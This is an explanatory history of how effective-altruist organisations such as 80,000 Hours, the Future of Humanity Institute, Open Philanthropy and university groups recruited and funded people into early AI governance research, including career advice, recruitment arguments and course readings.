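# Effective altruist recruitment into early AI governance research

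## Why effective altruists recruited people into AI governance

AI governance is the study and practice of how societies, states and companies make decisions about artificial intelligence. It became a separate research field in the second half of the 2010s, with few jobs and little funding. Many of the people who built it came through a few organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them, through careers as well as donations. These organisations advised students on what to work on, supported student groups, ran fellowships and paid salaries. They recruited people deliberately, for reasons effective altruists had largely worked out before the field existed.

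### From doing good to AI

The philosopher Peter Singer favours defining effective altruism as "a philosophy and social movement" that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to improve the world. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, points out that being both raises the awkward question of which philosophical commitments a person must hold to count as an effective altruist.

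Much of the early thinking came from two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) draws the lesson that donors who do not prioritise can easily lose 99% of the good their money could have done. Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that exchanged ideas with the movement throughout its existence.

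If donations differ this much, careers may too. According to *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, MacAskill co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the donors' organisation Giving What We Can. 80,000 Hours takes its name from the length of a career, 2,000 working hours a year for 40 years, as its own Benjamin Todd explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. The organisation's best-known advice is that the choice of problem matters a great deal. Benjamin Hilton, who worked there, repeated that advice on the podcast Clearer Thinking but warned that such guidelines are "normally all false in some way".

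Effective altruists choose among problems by comparing their scale (how much good a solution would do), their neglect (how few people and how little money already go to them) and their tractability (how much progress an extra person could make). Neglect matters because of diminishing returns, since the thirtieth researcher on a problem will usually change more than the three-thousandth. The three factors in effect multiply, so an enormous and neglected problem can rank first even when an extra person has only a small chance of making progress.

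The ideas of longtermism and existential risk also moved AI up the ranking. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, notes that FHI's work was closely tied to it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation, so longtermists give great weight to even a slight reduction in its probability. Even counting only the eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

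Ord and two colleagues at Oxford used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. According to Sandberg, their result makes a strong case that humanity's own inventions are a larger danger than natural threats such as asteroids. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that surpass human intelligence and how people might fail to control them.

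Safe AI also depends on governance, because even if researchers learned how to build it, companies and states would still have to choose to do so. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects and showed that a winner-takes-all prize can push developers to put speed before caution. That is a problem for political scientists, lawyers and economists as much as for programmers.

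A person can accept some steps in this reasoning and reject others. Someone who compares charities by their results may still give little weight to people who may live in a million years. It was also possible to accept longtermism but doubt that anybody in 2016 could do useful work on governing machines that nobody had built. Tractability was the weakest part of the case because the field had almost no record to judge by.

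### How small the field was

Neglect was easier to measure. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical research nonprofit, did almost all of this work, with $1.75 million between them. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had such programmes and spending had reached about $6.6 million, double the 2015 figure.

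Non-technical work lagged behind technical research, and budgets for "AI strategy" grew by only about 20% in 2016. FHI, together with a strategic research centre it had just opened, was the only large group in the area, and a new team at Yale on the global politics of AI worked for little or no pay. Farquhar thought the lag was probably because a pipeline for non-technical work is harder to specify than one for technical research. He suggested that the community establish one, perhaps by creating a master's or doctoral course.

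The number of people in the field was also small at first, then grew rapidly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI, including through policy work, at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published an estimate by Benjamin Hilton (2023) of about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Three quarters of them did technical research, which left roughly a hundred people worldwide working on strategy, governance and advocacy.

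All these figures depend on whom one counts. A reader of 80,000 Hours' profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* asked how a problem could top the movement's agenda for most of a decade and still have only 300 people working on it. The author replied that his definition was strict and excluded even his own time writing the profile. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, by technicalities, raises a more serious objection. It models the work of academics in adjacent areas and estimates that their contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as that of effective altruists. The author admits that the estimates are rough guesses, but if the conclusion is right, the problem was less neglected than it looked from inside the movement, and each new recruit was worth less. Farquhar's budgets are open to a similar doubt because they exclude people working on near-term AI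 policy.

Recruitment accounts for only part of the field's growth. 80,000 Hours, itself one of the recruiters, attributes some of the growth to the public interest that followed large language models, but maintains that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment.

### The multiplier argument

People who think AI governance needs more people can do the work themselves or recruit others to do it. The case for recruiting others is called the multiplier argument, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives it in its simplest form. Asya Bergal makes grants for "capacity building", funders' term for increasing the number and skill of people who work on a problem. She writes that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work, almost doubles the effect of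 their own career.

If someone with a 40-year career spends one year recruiting and brings in one equally able colleague who would otherwise have done nothing for the cause, the total rises from 40 years of work to 79. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the recruit had a chance *c* of joining anyway, the expected total is 39 + 40*p*(1 − *c*). This exceeds 40 when *p*(1 − *c*) is greater than 1/40, or 2.5%. That threshold is low, which explains much of the argument's appeal. It is higher if recruits are less able than the recruiter or leave early, and much higher if recruiting only brings forward a career that would have happened anyway, because the gain is then a few months or years instead of 40.

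80,000 Hours applies a discount of this kind to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with a team of seven. Nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 students now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can claim credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though, and at 1% the estimate would fall to about ten careers.

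Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade people of similar talent.

In *The haste consideration*, Matt Wage (2012) gave readers of 80,000 Hours a strong version of the argument for recruiting others. He guessed that most people, if they were strategic about it, could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves in under two years. If so, a person who spent two years persuading and then did nothing for the rest of their life would do at least as much good as one who waited two years and then devoted their life to altruism. Wage stated his assumptions, including the large one that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

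Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* expresses this as an annual rate of return *r*, where (1 + *r*)^*N* = 2 and *N* is the number of years it takes to produce another person like oneself. Wage's figure of two years gives an *r* of about 41%. The essay concludes that Wage was too optimistic about early recruiting, and the movement's later history supports this. Nine years after Wage, Ryan Carey reported in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that growth had fallen from above 50% a year around 2010 to around 10% in 2018–2020. At 10%, doubling takes more than seven years. Carey argued that if a movement will eventually reach everyone who is open to its ideas, an early recruit mostly makes that happen sooner.

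Carey also thought that each further recruit is harder to persuade, because people start with their best friends, then move on to other friends and friends of friends. He doubted that recruiting was worth the time it took from the ablest students' own preparation, and guessed that the right amount might be a month for some people and a year for others. Bergal, by contrast, thinks many recent hires in AI safety research and policy would do more good by founding or joining recruiting organisations. She relies partly on surveys in which people in the field named the programmes that had influenced them. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that in a promising area with no track record, direct work that shows there is something useful to do may itself be one of the best ways to attract people. AI governance in 2017 fits that description well.

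Carey's other complaint was that recruits do not change their minds when the movement's leaders do. A commenter, AGB, replied that recruiting could be worthwhile even if most recruits stayed behind. Suppose a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work, the recruiter then discovers a cause ten times better, and only a quarter of the recruits follow. The year of recruiting has still produced six months of work on the better cause, worth five years on the old one. Carey amended his post to concede that his complaint did not refute Wage. The exchange is relevant to AI because many effective altruists had joined to fight poverty, and the movement was asking them to switch to a very different cause.

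Recruitment can also multiply mistakes. Bergal writes that recruiters can, for example, misrepresent the ideas, put off potential allies or give power to people who misuse it. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. One of her readers argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of recruiting people to worry about existential risk, such recruiting has probably done net harm. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the laboratories must also credit it with the wider effort against catastrophic risk, and that without that effort the world would have faced the same dangers less prepared. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the recruiting.

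### The organisations

Only a few organizations acted on the argument in AI governance. 80,000 Hours gave advice, including a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy and strategy, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supported student groups and events. FHI offered young researchers a place to work. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, and its governance team was the largest. That team became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does research and runs fellowships for newcomers. Horizon, which came later, places fellows in policy jobs in Washington.

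Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the second grant stayed unspent because the university's Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process hires and later froze hiring.

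Of the main dates below, the one for Open Philanthropy's turn to AI safety comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The others come from the organisations themselves or from Sandberg, who was a member of FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Sandberg |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area | Timelines Wiki |
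| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale | GovAI |
| 2017 | The political scientist Allan Dafoe joins FHI and sets up its Governance of AI Program | Sandberg |
| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI inside FHI, as successor to the Yale and Oxford groups | GovAI |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent nonprofit | GovAI |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes, after the Faculty declines to renew its remaining contracts | Future of Humanity Institute |
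| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy takes the name Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |

### The route from idea to job

A student could pass through these organisations in order, hearing of the idea, joining a group, taking advice, doing a fellowship and getting a job, although nobody had designed them as a single system. Catherine Brewer took nearly all of these steps. According to Bergal, Brewer found 80,000 Hours while searching online for career information before university, then read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. At Oxford she joined the effective altruism group and argued about AI safety with the friends she made there. Someone in the group told her to apply for a summer fellowship. She then did a second fellowship, at GovAI, and as she was graduating she applied to Open Philanthropy, where she now works on AI governance grants.

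Brewer guesses that her Oxford friends led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, which in turn led to her first fellowship. Julian Hazell, a colleague who also did the GovAI fellowship, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but more slowly. Both accounts are more consistent with programmes speeding up careers than creating them, which makes a large difference to the multiplier calculation. Bergal says she chose these stories to illustrate her argument.

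Many people skipped stages or entered the field another way. Dafoe was already an academic when he arrived at FHI. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, volunteered at FHI for the lowest-level office tasks and was part of the governance programme by 2017. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on the technical side and later founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, started with a copy of *Superintelligence* he was given in his first week at university in 2015. The route through effective altruism has also become less typical. In Bergal's judgement, many more of the people now doing important work on AI safety came to it through the movement before 2023, while newcomers since then have more often encountered AI risk directly.

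## Career advice from 80,000 Hours

Catherine Brewer's route into AI governance began with an online search that led her to 80,000 Hours. The organisation dates from 2011, when Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, both about to graduate from Oxford, gave a lecture on choosing a career, and several people in the audience decided to change their plans. By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had advised over 7,500 people one-to-one. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its staff use such rankings to decide which careers to write about, whom to talk to and which vacancies to advertise.

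### From a ranking to a vacancy

80,000 Hours staff settled on their procedure in 2017, according to the organisation's *Annual review December 2017* (2017). They first agreed on a list of "priority paths", careers that excited them and that people usually overlook. They drew on a survey of leaders in the effective altruism community, their own view of what was holding back work on the top problems, and their judgement of where they could most easily help people get in. This was their first explicit list, and they added AI safety policy, AI safety strategy and expertise on China to it.

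Writers at 80,000 Hours then made the case for each path online. Beginners started with the career guide, which introduced the basic principles and effective altruism in general. Those who stayed could go on to profiles of particular problems, reviews of particular careers and, from June 2017, a podcast. People who reported a large career change had first visited the website about two years earlier on average.

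Many of these pages ended with an invitation to apply for a call. The profile on AI risk had about 3,000 unique views a month, and one or two excellent candidates a month applied through it. Calls with such candidates produced more career changes per hour of staff time than workshops did, so 80,000 Hours stopped running workshops in February 2017.

Applicants first wrote out their plans and questions. Those selected then talked with an adviser on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes, starting with whatever was keeping them from a decision and moving on to introductions, specific jobs and sources of funding. In September 2017 the website had 162,640 visitors, of whom about 3,000 spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review. The organisation received 225 applications that month and advised 41 people, about one for every 4,000 visitors. Advisers chose the applicants with the best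 chance of entering a priority path, and most of the people they advised were already involved in effective altruism to some degree.

Staff also searched for candidates on employers' behalf. A three-week trial in 2017 led to two hires. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it had run this headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021, paused it because calls looked more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. Staff had since done 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference.

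The job board started in 2017 with about ten vacancies. It drew 70,000 views that year, but staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it. By 2024 it listed about 5,500 vacancies a year, and the organisation knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity there that year. Staff surveyed 91 employers for 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the board. Some users had found fellowships there, including Horizon's in Washington.

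### Brundage's guide

The main text on AI policy was Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Brundage was a research fellow at FHI who had moved from energy policy to AI because it seemed more neglected. Robert Wiblin, director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed him about AI policy for the first episode of the podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), released on 6 June 2017, shortly after the guide. Wiblin referred confused listeners to the guide or to the profile of AI risk.

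Brundage divided AI policy into two parts. Short-term policy covers issues that society already faces, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covers issues that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced, such as geopolitical instability over superintelligent machines. He warned that the distinction was "not very solid", because the long-term issues might arrive sooner than many people expected.

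He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy specifically concerned highly capable future systems. He did not explain how he reached the figure, but it supports his ranking. He expected significantly higher benefits from work on long-term questions because so few people worked on them and the stakes were much larger. He thought short-term work was less likely to have a large effect, but that many people would need it to build skills and credibility, and that people working on an existing problem could be surer that the problem was real.

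He described four kinds of role: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting others. He favoured research for now because there were few good proposals to advocate. He warned that people could do harm by mistake, for example by emphasising the strategic advantage of AI and so making an arms race more likely.

His list of employers for long-term research was short, and he described it as "nearly comprehensive". The current version has two centres at Cambridge, the AI developers DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Harvard's Belfer Center, and GovAI. The GovAI entry is a later addition, since GovAI dates from 2018. Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the field and the links to a 2019 article on US careers and a reading from 2022 are also later additions. He named a much wider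 range of employers for short-term research, from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND to McKinsey, Amazon and the US aviation regulator.

With so few employers, a newcomer needed to know people. Brundage told readers to go to the conferences they could afford, join Facebook groups on AI safety, write to researchers, and express interest in places that had not advertised a job. Much of the field's analysis was unpublished, and on the podcast he mentioned Google Docs that people used internally. He recommended local effective altruism groups for gaining skills and meeting "like-minded collaborators". Readers who asked for coaching could also hear about vacancies in AI policy "that aren't yet being publicly advertised". This is sensible advice for one person looking for a job, but it has a drawback for the field, because jobs go more easily to people who already know someone in it.

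Brundage also offered the reading list as a rough test of fit. Finding everything on it boring was "probably a bad sign", and seeing gaps one could fill was a great one. He said the heavier items, such as AI textbooks, mattered more for researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "essential reading" for anyone interested in long-term policy, so the test could also filter people by their view of the subject, though only loosely, because the list also included a White House report, a book on robot ethics and course materials on algorithmic fairness.

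Seventeen people commented on drafts, including Todd and Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn of FHI, and Sebastian Farquhar, who had added up the field's budgets. Brundage noted that they did not necessarily agree with everything in the text. Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at Open Philanthropy, also commented and answered questions in an appendix. He thought it reasonable for smart, self-directed people to spend 50 to 500 hours on these questions to test their ability, and told them to apply for a grant if money was the obstacle. His best suggestion for a doctoral supervisor in AI policy was Dafoe. In the same year, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to 80,000 Hours, covering half of the $2.1 million that 80,000 Hours was raising. A reader could therefore get the ranking, the advice, a supervisor and possibly funding from the same small group of people.

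By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had identified five people who had moved towards AI policy or strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety after using material such as the guide and talking to staff. The other three were at leading universities and already working with people such as Dafoe, and two had decided to take doctorates. By comparison, over 15 people were aiming for research careers in technical AI safety because of the organisation.

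### More recruits than the field could use

Brundage's main recommendation was to "dive in headfirst". Less than four months later, on 27 September 2017, Flynn told effective altruists in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that most of them would have to wait. He was then FHI's main recruiter and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

Flynn thought that all other work was being delayed by slow progress on what he called "disentanglement research", which meant breaking a large, vague question into parts that other researchers can study. One such question is what path AI development might take and how the right policy would depend on that path. Very few people could do this work, and the only good sign that someone could was that they had done it before. Until they made progress, nobody knew whether to ask governments for, say, a national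 AI laboratory or stricter liability for accidents, and a bad law would be hard to undo. FHI also lacked the managers and administrators to take on many new researchers.

Flynn advised most people to prepare for later work by going to graduate school, looking for influential positions (especially in the US federal government), and staying active in effective altruism, where he hoped that a "strong self-reinforcing career network" would form. He thought people with knowledge of China, international relations or law could be useful sooner. He has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

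If he was right about 2017, the multiplier argument was weaker than it looked, because recruits the field could not yet use would spend the first years of their careers waiting. Waiting also had a drawback that he mostly left out, since governments would keep making AI policy with or without these people. In a related admission from 2018, included in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that it may have been inefficient to invest so heavily in content on AI policy before the pioneers of that career had clearly framed it.

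### The case for Washington

80,000 Hours' next large piece on the subject was *Working in US AI policy* (2019). Before publishing it, staff spoke with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers to government, as well as researchers at universities and AI companies. 80,000 Hours said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the piece was aimed at thoughtful Americans, particularly those who could get into a leading graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It saw room for hundreds of them and offered help from Niel Bowerman, its specialist on AI policy careers and a former assistant director of FHI.

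In their July 2023 revision of the article, staff say they expect the US government to have a large influence on advanced AI, directly or indirectly. They think that individual officials can change policy, that the government is short of people who understand AI, and that experience in government is useful even if the plan to work on AI fails. They also estimate that about 200 people should start careers in government, assuming that at least 20 senior posts should go to people who understand advanced AI and that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching one.

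In a long section of arguments against the career, the authors argue that the median person who takes this path will have little social impact. To have a large effect, someone must be in the right office at the right time with the right expertise, and the problem must be hard enough to need help but still possible to solve. States have often failed to solve problems that need international coordination, such as climate change. The authors would also generally prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to an equally senior one in Washington. They still recommend the career because the effect could be very large in the unlikely cases where these conditions are all met. Their warning about having little impact strengthened from "a chance" in 2019 to "a significant chance" in 2023.

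One of their doubts bears directly on recruitment through effective altruism. They do not know how much better the decisions of someone concerned about AI's long-term effects would be than those of a typical talented official. If the difference is small, the government could get most of the benefit by hiring able people with technical knowledge, whatever they think about the distant future.

### Counting changed careers

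For years the main measure at 80,000 Hours was the "significant plan change". Staff counted one when someone told them that 80,000 Hours had led them to switch career plans and that they expected to do more good as a result. In October 2015 staff began rating each change 0.1, 1 or 10 so that many small ones could not inflate the total (80,000 Hours, 2016). In 2017 they recorded 728 changes rated 0.1, 632 rated 1 and 50 rated 10, for an impact-adjusted total of about 1,205 (73 + 632 + 500).

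The total depended heavily on the rating scale. In 2017 staff decided that the best changes were worth much more than 10 and added ratings of 100 and 1,000. This doubled the year's total to roughly 2,400, about two-fifths of which came from one person rated 1,000. Many of the changes were still only plans. Staff estimated that about 40% of the people with high ratings that year had started to have an impact, while many others were in graduate school or applying to it.

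The counts also depend on what people would have done without the advice. By the end of 2017, staff had worked 19 person-years and recorded 100 changes rated 10. They had influenced 158 years of work for each year of their own if every change redirected 30 years of work, or 11 years if the advice only brought each change forward by two years.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, checked some of the top career changes in the 2018 review by asking the people involved for more detail. Some of them gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed, and she estimated that the review had credited it with twice its actual effect on the changes it tracked. 80,000 Hours called its credulity the most important mistake it found in 2019. It had been especially overoptimistic about people with ties to effective altruism, who were most of the people its advisers saw, because the community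 often helps such people change careers anyway.

The organisation then adopted two new measures, a close study of the most valuable changes and a quicker rating by fixed criteria. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, wrote that all its programmes in 2020 still aimed to cause more plan changes. That year 80,000 Hours tracked 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones. The standards differ too much to compare these figures with the 1,410 changes of 2017. The organisation now says that over 3,000 people have reported a significant change. It had already recorded 3,216 changes by November 2017, so the current number is probably a minimum rather than an up-to-date total.

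Its 2022 user survey has a similar limit. Of the respondents, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the effective altruist resource that had most influenced their careers, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced them too. Funders' surveys also rank 80,000 Hours highly. But people choose whether to answer such surveys, and users who got little from the advice have less reason to reply. In an appeal for responses to its yearly impact survey, 80,000 Hours told readers that it and its donors needed their stories to decide which programmes to continue.

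Calls and vacancies are easier to count, and 80,000 Hours gives these figures:

| Year | Applications for advice | Advising calls | Vacancies on the job board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 1,820 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 3,212 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 4,317 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 5,210 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 5,498 |

Applications grew tenfold while calls levelled off, so the number of calls per 100 applications fell from 31 to 14. On average, people rated the 2024 calls 6 out of 7 for usefulness.

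### The turn to AI

Between about 2017 and 2019, many engaged readers came to think 80,000 Hours cared about little except AI. In early 2020, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours informally polled several active effective altruists about the organisation's views, then asked his colleagues for their own. Those polled thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff did. 80,000 Hours responded by publishing longer lists of problems and careers and a podcast episode that discussed doubts about the movement's focus on AI. By July 2022, it thought its recent content had probably overcorrected.

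80,000 Hours made AI its explicit focus in March 2025. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff wrote that companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of what humans can, by 2030. They considered the risks significant and thought that people had done fairly little to reduce them. Older articles on other problems stayed online, but the job board team now spends less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. Bowerman had become chief executive in January 2024. The organisation's spending rose from about $770,000 in 2017 to $10.4 million in 2024, and it had about 50 staff by the end of 2025. It planned to publish a new edition of the career guide with Penguin Random House in May 2026, including two new chapters on AI.

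People who ask for career advice may not expect it to come with a contested ranking of the world's problems. Brundage estimated that more than nine-tenths of the work on AI policy in 2017 dealt with matters he ranked lower, and presumably many of the people doing that work would have disagreed with him. Readers also tend to miss qualifications. 80,000 Hours staff have found that their audience misunderstood their views on several subjects, and they think some misunderstanding is unavoidable when spreading complex ideas widely.

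To their credit, 80,000 Hours' writers give their reasons and their doubts. Brundage explained why someone might prefer short-term work, and the article on Washington lists many reasons not to go there. When readers of the 2025 announcement raised concerns, staff member Jess Binksmith replied that an explicit focus on AI should make it clearer what the organisation considers most pressing.

This is a good answer for people who only read the articles, since they can weigh the reasons and disagree. It is weaker for people who want practical help, because advisers chose applicants partly by their chance of entering a priority path. A student in 2017 who read and understood Brundage's guide but still preferred to work on biased algorithms would have had a harder time getting a call.

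## University groups and reading courses

Members of a student group could see a newcomer every week for a term, whereas an advising call with 80,000 Hours lasted an hour at most. Most groups began as general effective altruism clubs, with AI as one topic among several. From 2022, students increasingly founded clubs for AI safety alone, using much the same methods.

### From a free book to an application

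To get people to turn up, organisers at Stanford offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. Students who joined reading groups often got free copies of books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique by a student who had stayed away from one such group, mentions that newcomers could also book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice.

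Those who came back usually joined an introductory "fellowship", an unpaid course in which a few students and a facilitator met about eight times to discuss readings. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, by an organiser who had taken Stanford's version, describes the fellowship as a core programme of groups around the world. The organiser wanted something faster, so that keen students could move through the "funnel" at their own speed.

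A former president of Columbia's group described his own recruitment in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). He took the fellowship in his first year, enjoyed it and asked the organisers how to get more involved. They told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people building longtermist groups, and he flew out to both three months after joining. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference. At the retreat, nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it, although many of the ideas were new to him.

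As president, he led a fellowship, and in its last week he asked five students which problem they considered most pressing. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He pushed the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

The Global Challenges Project ran some of those workshops, paying students' expenses for three days of discussion about existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $441,000 for the project's workshops on AI and biotechnology. A student interested in governance could then take an online course in the subject, followed by a research fellowship such as one of the summer programmes in Cambridge.

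### The groups and their money

Students at Oxford had an AI governance reading group by 2020, and organisers elsewhere borrowed from its reading list. Effective Altruism Cambridge reached more people because it ran courses online. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that now runs them, spun out of the Cambridge group, according to Mitchell Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Richard Ngo, who has worked as a researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the first curriculum, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which covered technical AI safety. A governance track followed in late 2021.

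Stanford professors Steve Luby and Paul Edwards received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which paid for student research and sponsored a student group. In summer 2022, Gabriel Mukobi, an undergraduate who had come to AI through the effective altruism club, announced a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

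Harvard students had founded an AI safety team that spring. They admitted people who were at least ["considering career in alignment"](*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*).

 

In autumn 2022, a university AI safety group and its sister group at MIT grew from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organisations. They posted to the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, asked members to message their friends, and presented alignment more as an interesting technical problem than as a way to do good.

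According to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people applied for the introductory course, about 130 enrolled and about 60 were still attending when the update appeared. Two governance groups started with 15 people and still had 14. Retention was therefore 93% in the governance groups and 46% in the introductory course, but the governance groups were very small, and anyone who chose governance at a club that mainly advertised technical puzzles was probably already interested in it. The organisers attributed the dropouts partly to problems at MIT, where they started late and had no office. They had also scheduled the most popular technical readings for weeks 7 and 8, after many people had left.

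The organisers held two retreats for a total of 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several students said afterwards that they were much more likely to work on alignment or in a related field such as governance. People often feel that way after an intense weekend, and the organisers gave no figures on what those students did later.

More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this work, and several did it nearly full time. Open Philanthropy funded such work through a fellowship for university organisers, worth as much as $80,000 a year plus $14,500 for health insurance, with up to $100,000 a year for a group's expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism also offered some organisers stipends. The case for paying was that students who would otherwise need a job could spend the time on their group. The former Columbia president doubted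 this and thought most organisers came from wealthy families. He called his own pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the role more seriously. He proposed paying only those in need, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour.

### Eight weeks of AI governance

*AI Governance Course*, the first announcement of the governance track, said the track was created because the field had no introduction that large numbers of people could take. Participants met online in small groups for eight weeks of readings, then spent four weeks on a project. The course was free to them and cost BlueDot about £600 per person, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' course page from 2024. Student societies could run their own versions, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) passed the governance and alignment curricula on to its groups, so one reading list could shape discussions on many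 campuses.

Reynolds (2023) listed the readings by week in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. Week 1 was about machine learning, with videos on neural networks and Ben Buchanan's paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. Week 2 introduced catastrophic risks and included a reading on specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its literal goal in a way its designers did not want. Week 3 covered why safety might be hard to achieve, including readings by Jacob Steinhardt on how deception could emerge in AI systems and by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why safety is hard to measure.

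The remaining weeks covered possible responses. Week 4 dealt with standards and regulation for the most capable models, including tests for dangerous abilities. Week 5 dealt with states that do not regulate. BlueDot Impact's overview, *AI Governance (2023)*, explains the proposed answer, in which a coalition of cautious countries keeps its lead in AI through export controls on chips, better information security and immigration policy, and uses that lead to reduce risks. Week 6 was about enlarging the coalition by treaty. Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chip use to check whether a country was breaking rules on training large models, and Ben Garfinkel surveyed cryptographic methods that might allow checks without exposing secrets.

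Week 7 covered other proposals, including OpenAI's charter and Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown, along with Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the field. An earlier version of the course had assigned two sections of Dafoe's agenda in week 4. Week 8 covered career advice, with guides to strategy research and to policy work in the United States, Europe and China.

The reading and videos took less than twelve hours in total. By week 4, when participants were choosing among remedies for extreme risks, most of what they had read argued that the risks were real. They did encounter disagreement about remedies, such as whether to keep a lead over rivals or slow everyone down. But no reading focused mainly on biased algorithms, surveillance or workers' rights, and none argued that worry about superintelligence was misplaced. The closest was Vael Gates's account of how AI researchers saw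 the technology.

The authors also came from a small group. BlueDot and its course site produced 11 of the 40 core items, Karnofsky wrote three, and four more had a lead author who had worked at GovAI. This was partly because few others had written on the subject. BlueDot said openly that the course was about extreme risks, but a newcomer could easily have taken it for an introduction to AI governance as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list* was better in this respect because it stated its perspective at the top and linked to lists compiled from other perspectives.

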